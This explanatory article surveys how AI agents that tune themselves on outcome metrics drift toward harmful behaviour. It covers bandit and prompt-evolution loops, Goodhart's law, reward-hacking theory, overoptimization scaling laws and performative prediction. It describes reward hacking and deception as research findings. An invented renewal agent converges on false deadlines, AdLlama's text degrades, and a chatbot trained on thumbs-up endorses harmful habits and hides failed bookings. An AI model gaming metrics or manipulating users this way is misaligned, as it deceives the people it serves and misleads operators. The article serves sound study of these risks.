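# Agents that tune themselves on outcome metrics: how their behaviour drifts and what limits can contain it

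## How an agent tunes itself on results

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that works at a task by choosing its own messages and actions, such as answering customers, writing advertisements or editing code. Many agents change only when an engineer changes them, but others adjust their behaviour as they work to raise a number that the operator records after each action. For example, if one sales pitch brings in more renewals than another, the agent uses it more. The number never captures everything the operator wants, so an agent can keep raising it while doing the job worse. Operators of such agents therefore need to limit how far an agent may change and what evidence it may act on.

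The *outcome metric* is the recorded number, such as a renewal rate, a click rate or the share of replies that earned a thumbs-up. The *intended result* is what the operator or the user wants, such as a customer who renews because the service is useful. The outcome metric measures it only in part. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing a message or action in a given situation, usually a set of probabilities. For example, when a customer complains about the price, the agent might offer a discount 30% of the time and explain the features the other 70%. Tuning changes the policy. *Metric gaming* means raising the outcome metric in a way that does nothing for the intended result, or damages it. A single update can produce it. *Reward-driven drift* is a cumulative change in behaviour away from the intended result, over repeated updates that each raised the metric.

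### The loop, step by step

The language-learning app Duolingo, for example, once chose each practice reminder at random from a pool of templates, and later built an agent to find the best template for each learner each day. The agent acts by sending a reminder, and a log records the result. A 2020 dataset from Duolingo Research covers 200 million reminders over 35 days, with the template used and whether the person "converted" within two hours, which is the outcome metric. Learning Spanish is closer to the intended result, but two hours is too short to observe it.

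The next step is credit assignment, which means deciding which part of the agent's behaviour produced the result. With one template and one response, this mostly involves comparing averages. It gets much harder when a support agent makes thirty tool calls and then receives one bad rating. *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, recommends collecting feedback on single actions (whether the tool call succeeded), on whole tasks, and on whole sessions (whether the user got what they came for). The system then proposes a change, in this example a higher probability for the template that did well. The changed agent serves the next users, and the system uses their responses in the next round.

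*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) writes the same cycle as H_k = Update(H_{k−1}, B_k). H is the agent's harness, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control code around a model, and B_k is the batch of runs in round k together with their scores. If no proposed change passes, H stays as it was. The process counts as a loop, rather than a repair, only if accepted changes carry over into later runs and the mechanism for making further changes stays in place. Proposed changes may revise the agent's internal checks but not the final scorer. The paper uses "self-evolution" for the process and "self-improvement" for a gain that a comparison has established, which is a useful distinction because a loop can run smoothly without improving anything.

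### What an update can alter

An agent's *update surface* is the part of it that tuning is allowed to change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts update surfaces into model, context, tools and architecture. Operators of messaging systems often tune something simpler than any of these, the number of people who see each message, and leave the messages themselves unchanged.

The usual method is a bandit algorithm, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to find the one that pays best while wasting as few coins as possible on the others. For an agent testing messages, the variants are the machines and the users are the coins. In Thompson sampling, one version of the method, each variant receives traffic in proportion to the current probability that it is the best. Suppose text A has drawn 30 clicks from 1,000 views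 and text B 40 from 1,000. If the algorithm started by treating all click rates as equally likely, it now calculates a roughly 88% chance that B is better, and B gets about that share of the next batch.

Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, ran this procedure at Meta on 50 ad texts, ten written by people and forty produced by a language model refining the human ones. The best machine-refined text drew 45.1% more engagement than the best human text, though the best of forty would tend to beat the best of ten even if the two groups were equally good. People had reviewed the texts before launch and the bandit could not write new ones, so the worst it could do was send everyone the most objectionable approved text. That limit disappears when a language model writes the texts live. In *Tailored Behavior-Change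 Messaging for Physical Activity*, a 2025 deployment study, a bandit picks the type of message and a language model writes it. Participants accepted more of these messages than of fixed templates chosen by a bandit alone (the two also differed noticeably in length), but there was no longer a fixed list of messages that people could review beforehand.

Retraining changes the model itself by altering its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. An operator can do this often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor retrains its coding model on users' responses as often as every five hours. The drawback is that nobody can read a change in weights the way anyone can compare two versions of a prompt line by line. Wei and colleagues point out that finding out how two versions of a model differ may take a controlled experiment.

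Rewriting instructions changes the text the model reads before each task and keeps its weights fixed. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely cited way to do this. The method, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps a pool of candidate prompts. In each round it picks one, runs the agent on a small batch of tasks, and collects the scores, the transcripts and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A language model uses these to work out which instruction was at fault and rewrites it. The new prompt enters the pool only if it beats its parent on the same batch. To avoid getting stuck on one early success, GEPA chooses the next prompt to edit from among those that do best on at least one task, rather than always choosing the overall leader. In one example, a one-line instruction asking for a search query grew into a page of advice on looking for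 whatever the first search had missed. Across six benchmark tasks, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

Those benchmarks test skills such as mathematics and question answering, where the score closely reflects the intended result. But the algorithm accepts any score between 0 and 1. An operator could supply a renewal rate, and the same procedure would write instructions that raise renewals, using whatever methods it drew from the transcripts.

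An agent can also tune its memory, though memory is not sharply distinct from instructions. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method from 2025, has a model keep a file of strategies and code snippets from its past attempts and consult it on later ones. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Context Engineering* that letting a model rewrite the whole file can lower its accuracy. On AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks with email and other everyday apps, accuracy was 66.7% when the file had grown to 18,282 tokens (word fragments). At the next step, the model condensed the file to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without a file.

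Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), a method from Zhang and colleagues, changes a playbook of short numbered entries, each with counters for how often it helped or misled. One component attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into a few new entries, which ordinary code adds to the playbook without changing the rest. On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 57.2% without an answer key, because code that fails to run signals a mistake. Results were mixed where such signals were missing. When ACE learned as it worked through the tasks without correct answers, accuracy on labelling financial documents dropped from 70.7% to 67.3%, while accuracy on a second financial benchmark rose by 11 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to misleading feedback that polluted the playbook. A successor, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic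 Skill Evolution* (2026), also evolves the procedure the agent uses to build its context.

Agents can also write their own tools. Wei and colleagues relay a case in which the coding agent Codex, working on spreadsheets from a company's regional offices, created tools for batch look-up and summarising and kept them for later jobs. On the first task its tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but the task took 54.9% longer and used 15.7% more tokens. A separate series of tasks showed savings from the second task onward, though the two reports disagree about the resources the first task used. After the first task, a self-tuning loop would have kept the new tools if it measured tool calls but discarded them if it measured time.

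### A real case: ad text trained on clicks

Text Generation, a feature of Meta's Ads Manager, suggests variations on an advertiser's draft. The advertiser can edit the suggestions, ignore them or run up to five texts. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues retrained the model behind this feature on click performance and named the result AdLlama (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

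They started with about 7 million pairs of human-written ads, identical except for the body text, and counted the ad with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the better one in each pair. On these pairs they trained a reward model, a second model that gives any ad text a score r. The probability that text 1 beats text 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. On pairs outside its training data, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, which is not much better than chance but was apparently enough with millions of pairs.

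Reinforcement learning then pushed the ad-writing model toward texts with high scores. For a draft x and a generated text y, training maximised the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) − α · length(y)

The middle term is a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities π move away from those of a fixed reference model, and the last term penalises length because the texts otherwise came out too long. Even with both penalties, the scores kept going up while the writing, after a certain number of steps, became irrelevant or repetitive. This is a small-scale case of gaming a metric, here the reward model's score. Jiang and colleagues dealt with it by using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human labelling to choose which saved version of the model to use.

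The test ran for ten weeks from February 2024 on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. A random half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% against 3.1% (p = 0.03). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, though no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers were satisfied with the suggestions. The extra variations also gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may come from the wider choice rather than better writing.

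Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views, ads and variations. They did not measure whether the texts were accurate, whether they misled readers, or whether anyone who clicked regretted it. They also did not measure purchases, which they say are too rare to give a clean signal, and used click-through as a proxy instead. The 6.7% is decent evidence that training on clicks produces clicks, but it doesn't show whether the people who clicked were better or worse off.

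AdLlama also had only one round of training on ad results. Those results came from past human-written ads, and a person still had to choose each text the model wrote before it ran. Jiang and colleagues suggest using the results of the model's own ads in further rounds of training, which would close the loop.

### Why operators want such loops

The simplest reason to tune an agent on results is that nobody is good at predicting what will work. *LOLA* (Ye, 2024) tested three ways of using language models to pick the winning headline, using data from 17,681 headline tests by the publisher Upworthy, and none was highly accurate. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with 50 texts, the text that the predictive model ranked highest finished 43rd. What works depends on real users, who are hard to simulate, and Cursor gives this difficulty as its reason for training on live responses.

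*Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reports that a bandit algorithm raised a composite of long watch time and positive reactions, such as likes, by 3.23% without adding computation or delay. The algorithm only chose which still image to show. Loops that edit prompts and memory also work on a rented model whose weights the operator cannot change. AWS lists less manual tuning among the benefits of such loops, but says every change should be tested offline first, because noisy feedback can make an agent worse and a bad automatic update reaches every user at once.

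### Telling drift from noise, new users and learning

An operator who sees an agent's metrics or behaviour change has to rule out several explanations, including chance, before calling it drift. If the two ad texts with 30 and 40 clicks had the same appeal, a gap of ten clicks or more would still appear about a quarter of the time. Random variation has no consistent direction and shrinks as data accumulate, but a tuning loop can make its effects last by sending more traffic to a lucky variant or basing the next prompt on a lucky one.

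The users may also have changed. A policy is a rule for responding to situations, so an agent whose customers shift from students to companies will write differently under the very same policy, and its renewal rate will move too. Write M(π, P) for the average outcome metric when policy π serves population P. The change since launch then splits into two parts:

M(π_t, P_t) − M(π_0, P_0) = [M(π_t, P_t) − M(π_0, P_t)] + [M(π_0, P_t) − M(π_0, P_0)]

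The first bracket is the effect of the tuning and the second is the effect of the new population. To separate them, the operator keeps a frozen copy of the launch version and gives it to a random sample of current users. If the renewal rate has risen from 60% to 66% and the frozen copy now gets 64%, the change in users accounts for four points of the rise and the tuning for two. Lee and colleagues avoid the same confusion when training their predictive model by comparing ads only within the same randomised experiment, because audience, season and placement shift the baseline from one campaign to the next.

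Ordinary learning is hard to distinguish from drift because the two look the same on the metric. A sales agent may raise renewals by two points by answering questions more clearly, or by mentioning the cancellation terms less and less. In both cases the agent's policy changes, the changes accumulate, and every update raises renewals. More data on renewals will not distinguish the two, however carefully the operator randomises. The operator needs evidence about the intended result from outside the metric, such as refund requests, interviews with customers some months later, or a person's review of the messages.

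## Why tuning on a metric produces drift

A tuning loop keeps whatever raised the outcome metric. For this to produce reward-driven drift, four things have to be true:

1. The outcome metric omits something that matters to the intended result.
2. Some message the agent could send scores higher by sacrificing what the metric omits.
3. Updates select on the score alone.
4. The loop explores enough to find that message.

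If all four conditions hold, drift follows even without a bug in the algorithm or any intention to deceive. Drift may never start if one of them fails.

### An invented renewal agent

This example and its figures are invented. A company's agent writes to customers whose subscriptions are about to run out, using three styles of message. Plain reminders make up 90% of its messages, and 10% of the customers who get one renew. Another 9% of messages are urgent but true ("your access ends on Friday"), and 11% of those customers renew. The last 1% give a false deadline ("this price ends tonight"), and 13% renew. After refunds and complaints, the true value of a message to the company is 10 for the plain style, 10.5 for the urgent one and 4 for the false deadline, in arbitrary units.

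The tuning loop receives only the renewal rates. In each round, it multiplies every style's share of messages by exp(20 × renewal rate), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Relative to the plain style, the urgent style grows by 22% a round (e^0.2 ≈ 1.22) and the false deadline by 82% (e^0.6 ≈ 1.82).

| Round | Plain | Urgent but true | False deadline | Renewal rate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
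| Start | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10.1% | 10.0 |
| 4 | 74% | 17% | 9% | 10.4% | 9.5 |
| 8 | 35% | 17% | 47% | 11.6% | 7.2 |
| 12 | 6% | 6% | 88% | 12.7% | 4.8 |

After eight rounds, renewals have risen from 10.1% to 11.6%, while the true value of an average message has fallen from 10.0 to 7.2. Every update raised the metric. Halfway through, true value has fallen by less than 5%, which an operator could easily attribute to a bad month. The urgent style is the best of the three for the company, but its share peaks at about 19% in round six, then falls as the false deadline becomes more common.

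When updates are small, the average true value changes each round by roughly 20 times the covariance between renewal rate and true value across the messages the agent currently sends, so the sign of the covariance determines the direction of the drift. Tuning changes the mix of messages, so the covariance can start positive and later turn negative. Suppose the false deadline had started at 0.01% of messages instead of 1%. At first the loop would mostly move customers from the plain style to the urgent one, and the average true value would rise from 10.04 to 10.11 by round seven. By round 16 it would be 8.3. An operator who compared renewals with refunds and complaints during the first few rounds would have found that they agreed, and might have stopped checking.

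### How each condition can fail

Sometimes the metric omits nothing important. If a program's task is to win at chess, the result of the game measures exactly what is wanted. Businesses rarely have such a metric, because much of what they want happens late or happens to customers who never report it. An omission is also harmless when the agent cannot affect what is omitted. For instance, the renewal rate omits how well the company's product works, but an agent that only writes renewal messages cannot make the product worse.

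The agent may also have no harmful message that scores well. If the company deletes the false deadline from the list, the urgent style has the higher renewal rate and the higher true value of the two remaining messages. The same loop and metric then send the urgent style to more customers, and true value rises toward 10.5. Deleting the message works only if the agent chooses from a fixed list, because a language model that writes each message live can phrase a false deadline in countless ways.

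Updates are no longer selected on the score alone when something else can stop them, such as a reviewer, a guardrail metric or a limit on how far the policy may move. This applies to the whole process, not just the algorithm. If a company runs a cautious algorithm but each quarter a manager keeps whichever version of the agent brought in the most renewals, the manager's choice is also an update selected on the score.

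The loop in the example multiplies existing shares, so a style that starts at exactly 0% stays there, but any other starting share only delays the result. At 1%, false deadlines overtake plain reminders in round eight, and at 0.01% they do so in round 16. The example gives the loop exact renewal rates, which makes its results more reliable than they would be in practice. With 1,000 messages a round and a 1% starting share, only ten messages would carry a false deadline in the first round, and there is about a one-in-four chance that none of those ten customers would renew. A small company might therefore never discover that false deadlines raise renewals, while a company with millions of customers would learn it quickly. Language models rarely give any sentence a probability of exactly zero, and they have been trained on plenty of sales copy, so a model that writes its own messages would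 probably include a false deadline sooner or later.

Most businesses that tune on results satisfy the first condition, and the simplest loops satisfy the third by design. The main disagreement, and most of the theory, is about how often a harmful message scores best and how soon a loop finds it.

### Four ways a metric and a goal come apart

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms, all of which could affect the renewal agent.

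In *regressional* Goodhart, the metric correlates imperfectly with the goal, so picking the top scorer partly selects for the difference between the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. A message from the agent that brought in 13% renewals in a small test was probably both good and lucky, so it will do somewhat worse when sent to everyone. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest kind of Goodhart to deal with, because a statistician can discount high scores in advance.

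*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the system outside the range in which the correlation held. If 1% of messages carry a false deadline, hardly any customer sees two of them, but if 88% do, customers receive repeated "final" offers and start to warn their friends. This kind is harder to anticipate because data from the ordinary range may not show the change.

*Causal* Goodhart comes from mistaking a correlation for a cause. Satisfied customers tend to renew, so renewals and satisfaction rise and fall together in the company's records. But a false deadline can also produce renewals, while leaving satisfaction unchanged or lowering it.

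*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes *adversarial* Goodhart as involving other parties who try to game the chosen proxy. A reseller who earns a commission on each renewal could renew dormant accounts and cancel them later. The agent's loop would then spread whatever message those accounts happened to receive.

The remedies differ. More renewal data will expose a lucky message but not a harmful one.

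### When a metric cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a metric could be safe to raise by any means. They call a metric and the true reward *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the metric but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the metric is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

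The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. If the operator rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the metric is unhackable. The robot may skip the kitchen, but a plan that scores higher than another is never worth less. Rewarding the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much. Roughly, a metric can safely omit things as long as their combined value is never greater than the value of any single thing it includes.

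This depends on the robot either cleaning each room or not, which gives it only eight possible plans. The metric that covers two rooms becomes hackable once the robot can also clean a room with some probability. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, its score rises to 0.5 and its worth falls to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Suppose the set of allowed policies has volume, meaning that it contains a region where the action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction. Then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them is constant and so useless as a guide. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If policies are plotted by those frequencies,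 the metric and the true reward each rise steadily in some direction. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change in policy raises the metric and lowers the true reward. Restricting the agent to policies that already score well does not help, since that set has volume too.

The result applies even to agents that seem safe. If an honest style with a 13% renewal rate and a true value of 12 replaces the false deadline in the invented example, renewal rates rank the three styles in order of true value. But the loop sets the share of recipients who get each style. Sending the plain style to 70% and the new style to 30% gives a renewal rate of 10.9% and a true value of 10.6. Sending everyone the urgent style gives 11% and 10.5, so switching to it from the mix raises the metric and lowers the true value. Restricting an agent to a short list of reviewed texts therefore does not restrict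 it to a short list of policies if it may mix the texts in any proportion.

Agents that can only choose from a finite set of policies, such as one style for all customers, are an exception. Skalse and colleagues show that for any true reward, some useful metric orders the policies in such a set differently and is still unhackable. It treats some policies as equal where the true reward separates them, or the reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result. The exception fails if the action frequencies of all the policies lie on a single line, as they do when every policy is a blend of the same two. A metric can then only sort the policies in one order or its reverse, so it either agrees with the true reward completely or is hackable.

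The exception guarantees that some safe metric exists, but not that the operator's existing metric is safe. If the company picks one of the original three styles and uses it for everyone, the renewal rate still ranks the false deadline highest. To find this out, the company has to know the true value of each policy on the list, which is feasible for three texts but not for everything a language model might write.

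Skalse and colleagues also admit that their definition is perhaps too strict. It counts any reversal, however small, and the one in the honest version of the example is a loss of 0.1 out of 10.6. They stress that hacking is far from guaranteed when a metric is hackable. Their theorem strongly supports the claim that some higher-scoring but worse policy nearly always exists, but experiments are needed to determine how bad that policy is and whether a loop will reach it.

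### How true reward changes with more optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known early experiment on how far a model can be optimized against a metric before the results get worse. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those comparisons. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

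The researchers plotted both scores against the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the initial policy π₀. This is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the optimized policy's own outputs, and the unit is the nat. For the invented renewal agent it is about 1.6 nats after eight rounds. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with two formulas:

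- Best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gains are gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still held when they extended the experiment to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

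Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, because training ended at a smaller KL divergence but the gold score at any given divergence was no better. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for similar gains, so a divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

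These results come from models that are now several generations old, but later work has found the same curve shape in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted win rates as judged by GPT-4, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Overoptimization therefore occurred even without an explicit proxy. Correcting for answer length did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

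Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance should grow with the amount of data. In their model, the most true reward that any policy can gain is

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true reward across possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit. If K is well below log(pM), the operator is leaving gains on the table, and if it is well above, the policy is moving further than the data can justify. Logarithms grow slowly, so a hundred times more comparisons buys only about 4.6 extra nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.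 It explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

An operator should be careful about taking a KL budget from this formula. The proof assumes that whoever collects the comparisons picks the pairs without any information about the rewards, but a self-tuning agent collects most of its data on messages that already scored well. A more basic difference is that the proxies in these experiments learned to estimate the gold score from the gold model's own labels, so more data brings them closer to it, but more data does not bring the renewal rate closer to true value.

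Gao and colleagues also checked whether noise alone could explain the falling curves. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true reward, or half a point if the two variances are equal. Under these assumptions, true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls, so something else must have caused the decline in the experiment.

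In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it does harm. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and metric, that is, how often the two differ by a very large amount. Long tails make harm more likely. If the agent's worst messages are slight exaggerations, tuning on renewals may just stop helping. The danger is greater if a few rare messages gain a lot of renewals by doing a lot of damage, and the operator has the least data on rare messages.

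### An agent that changes its own audience

In practice the agent's messages also affect which customers stay and what they respond to, which the discussion so far has left out. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives, and it is auto-induced when the system's own behaviour causes it. Their main example is a news recommender that operators judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can score higher by predicting better or by making its users' clicks easier to predict. It might drive away readers with varied tastes or narrow the tastes of those who stay.

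Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes. A shift becomes a problem when it raises the metric in a way the operator did not intend.

An algorithm that gets no credit for future benefits can still learn to invest in its audience if the training process around it favours learners that do. Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of effect with a small game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. They set the learner to count only the current round, which gave it no reason to cooperate, and with a basic learning algorithm it almost never did. Then they added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward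 stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often began to cooperate. Learners that had cooperated earlier tended to have higher scores when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them.

The same effect appeared without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value, settled into cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move was correlated with its previous one, so it overestimated the reward for cooperating.

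Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever topic appears at the top and come back more or less often depending on how much they like it. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate and also made the user base and the users' interests change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The extra shift appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that stronger learners are more prone to it. The simulation shows that a selection process can speed up such shifts when they are possible, but it isn't evidence about how real readers behave, because the researchers built the shifts in.

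The remedy tested, context swapping, rotates the learners through different copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own investments. It reduced cooperation in the small game to near the baseline in most settings, but did not work well in the simulated recommender.

Many companies run an outer loop without calling it one. For example, a company might give each version of its agent a separate group of customers for three months, then keep the version with the best renewal rate. This rewards any version that drove off its sceptical customers early. Comparing the agent with a frozen copy of its launch version would not reveal this, because the comparison treats a change in the customers as separate from the tuning, even though the tuned agent may have caused it. To check whether it did, the operator needs a group of customers who have only ever dealt with the frozen copy.

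### Stable policies that are not good ones

If an agent changes its audience and then learns from the changed audience, the process might settle or go on forever. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when it settles. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

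Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result from using the model. Retraining fits a new model to the data that the last one produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_t)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its deployment gives back the same model. Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can shift when the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this shift with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which ensures there is only one best fit. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

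If two operators start from different models and both retrain once, the distance between their new models is at most εβ/γ times the distance between the old ones. When ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than one, and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. With a factor of one half, ten rounds shrink the distance to that model about a thousandfold. When ε is γ/β or more, convergence can fail. In an extreme case that Perdomo and colleagues describe, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

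A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), restates the condition and notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails. The theorem does not cover a language model whose weights change, because the training losses of large neural networks do not generally have the minimum curvature it requires. Such an agent may still settle without the guarantee, and *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) makes the same point about agents that rewrite themselves. Sengupta's design keeps the base model frozen and mainly tunes the probabilities of a few written instructions, partly so that the size of each change can be measured.

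A model can also be stable under retraining without having the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. On one kind of toss, the probability of heads is ½ + μ + εθ, and the model forecasts ½ + θ. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the model forecasts 75% heads and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. Squared error is lowest at θ = ⅓, where the model forecasts 83% heads and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. This forecast is worse calibrated, but the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

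Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the lowest-error model are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. A model with little influence over its data will therefore settle near the best achievable score on the outcome metric. But in the coin example, the model gets the best score by using its forecast to push the coin. If it were forecasting people instead, pushing them would often be the behaviour the operator wanted to avoid.

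The renewal agent also has a stable policy, and its loop is moving toward it. Once every message carries a false deadline, another round of tuning changes nothing, so renewals stay at 13% and true value stays at 4. An operator who watches only for sudden changes in behaviour would see none.

### Would simpler metrics be enough?

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (October 2026) argues that AI companies train their models relentlessly on imperfect metrics such as user approval, engagement and task completion, and that this produces cheating, overconfidence and flattery. To prevent this, he recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models that stay within clearly defined domains such as legal work.

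The advice about domains is sound for limiting drift, because a narrower agent has fewer harmful messages available. The advice about metrics asks for both simplicity and resistance to gaming, which often don't occur together. A renewal is about as simple as a metric can be, and the agent cannot fake it because it is a payment, but the false deadline still raises it. In the cleaning example, rewarding the attic alone is simpler than rewarding the attic and the bedroom, but if the robot can only clean a room or leave it, only the simpler metric is hackable. Skalse and colleagues also cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on metrics that cover only some of the things that matter. Under certain assumptions, including diminishing returns, optimizing such a metric can drive the true reward arbitrarily low.

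Making a metric harder to game usually means making it cover more. Suppose the company counts only renewals that are not refunded within 60 days, and six in ten customers who renewed under a false deadline get a refund in that time. The renewal rate for the false-deadline style falls from 13% to 5.2%, and the loop phases it out. This large improvement is consistent with Skalse's theorem, since a metric can be hackable in theory and do little harm in practice. But each round of tuning now takes at least two months, and a customer who feels cheated but never asks for a refund still counts as a success.

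A better metric also does not determine how the agent raises it. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, adding an outer loop changed what the learners did, even though the metric stayed the same.

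## Experiments that tune messages for approval, sales and votes

Since 2024, several teams have tested whether language models that write to people learn high-scoring but harmful policies when tuned, the risk identified in Skalse and colleagues' theorem. Most used simulated audiences, partly because training a chatbot to exploit real users would be hard to justify.

### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up

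Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on the approval of simulated users. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model with some safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The top sixteenth of conversations served as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then trained the chatbot on these examples with KTO, a method that needs only single replies marked good or bad, to make replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the disapproved ones less likely. They repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

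There were four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** Users describe a habit such as gambling or drug use, and give high ratings if the chatbot endorses what they want to do.
- **Booking.** The chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see that it failed.
- **Advice on an action.** The user is wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they go ahead they enjoy it, which improves their later ratings.
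- **Political questions.** The user's question gives away a political opinion, and the chatbot can agree with it.

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere, with some lapses when users asked about an action. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because KTO has no special means of exploration and can only reinforce what the chatbot happens to say, and the chatbot's safety training discouraged harmful behaviour.

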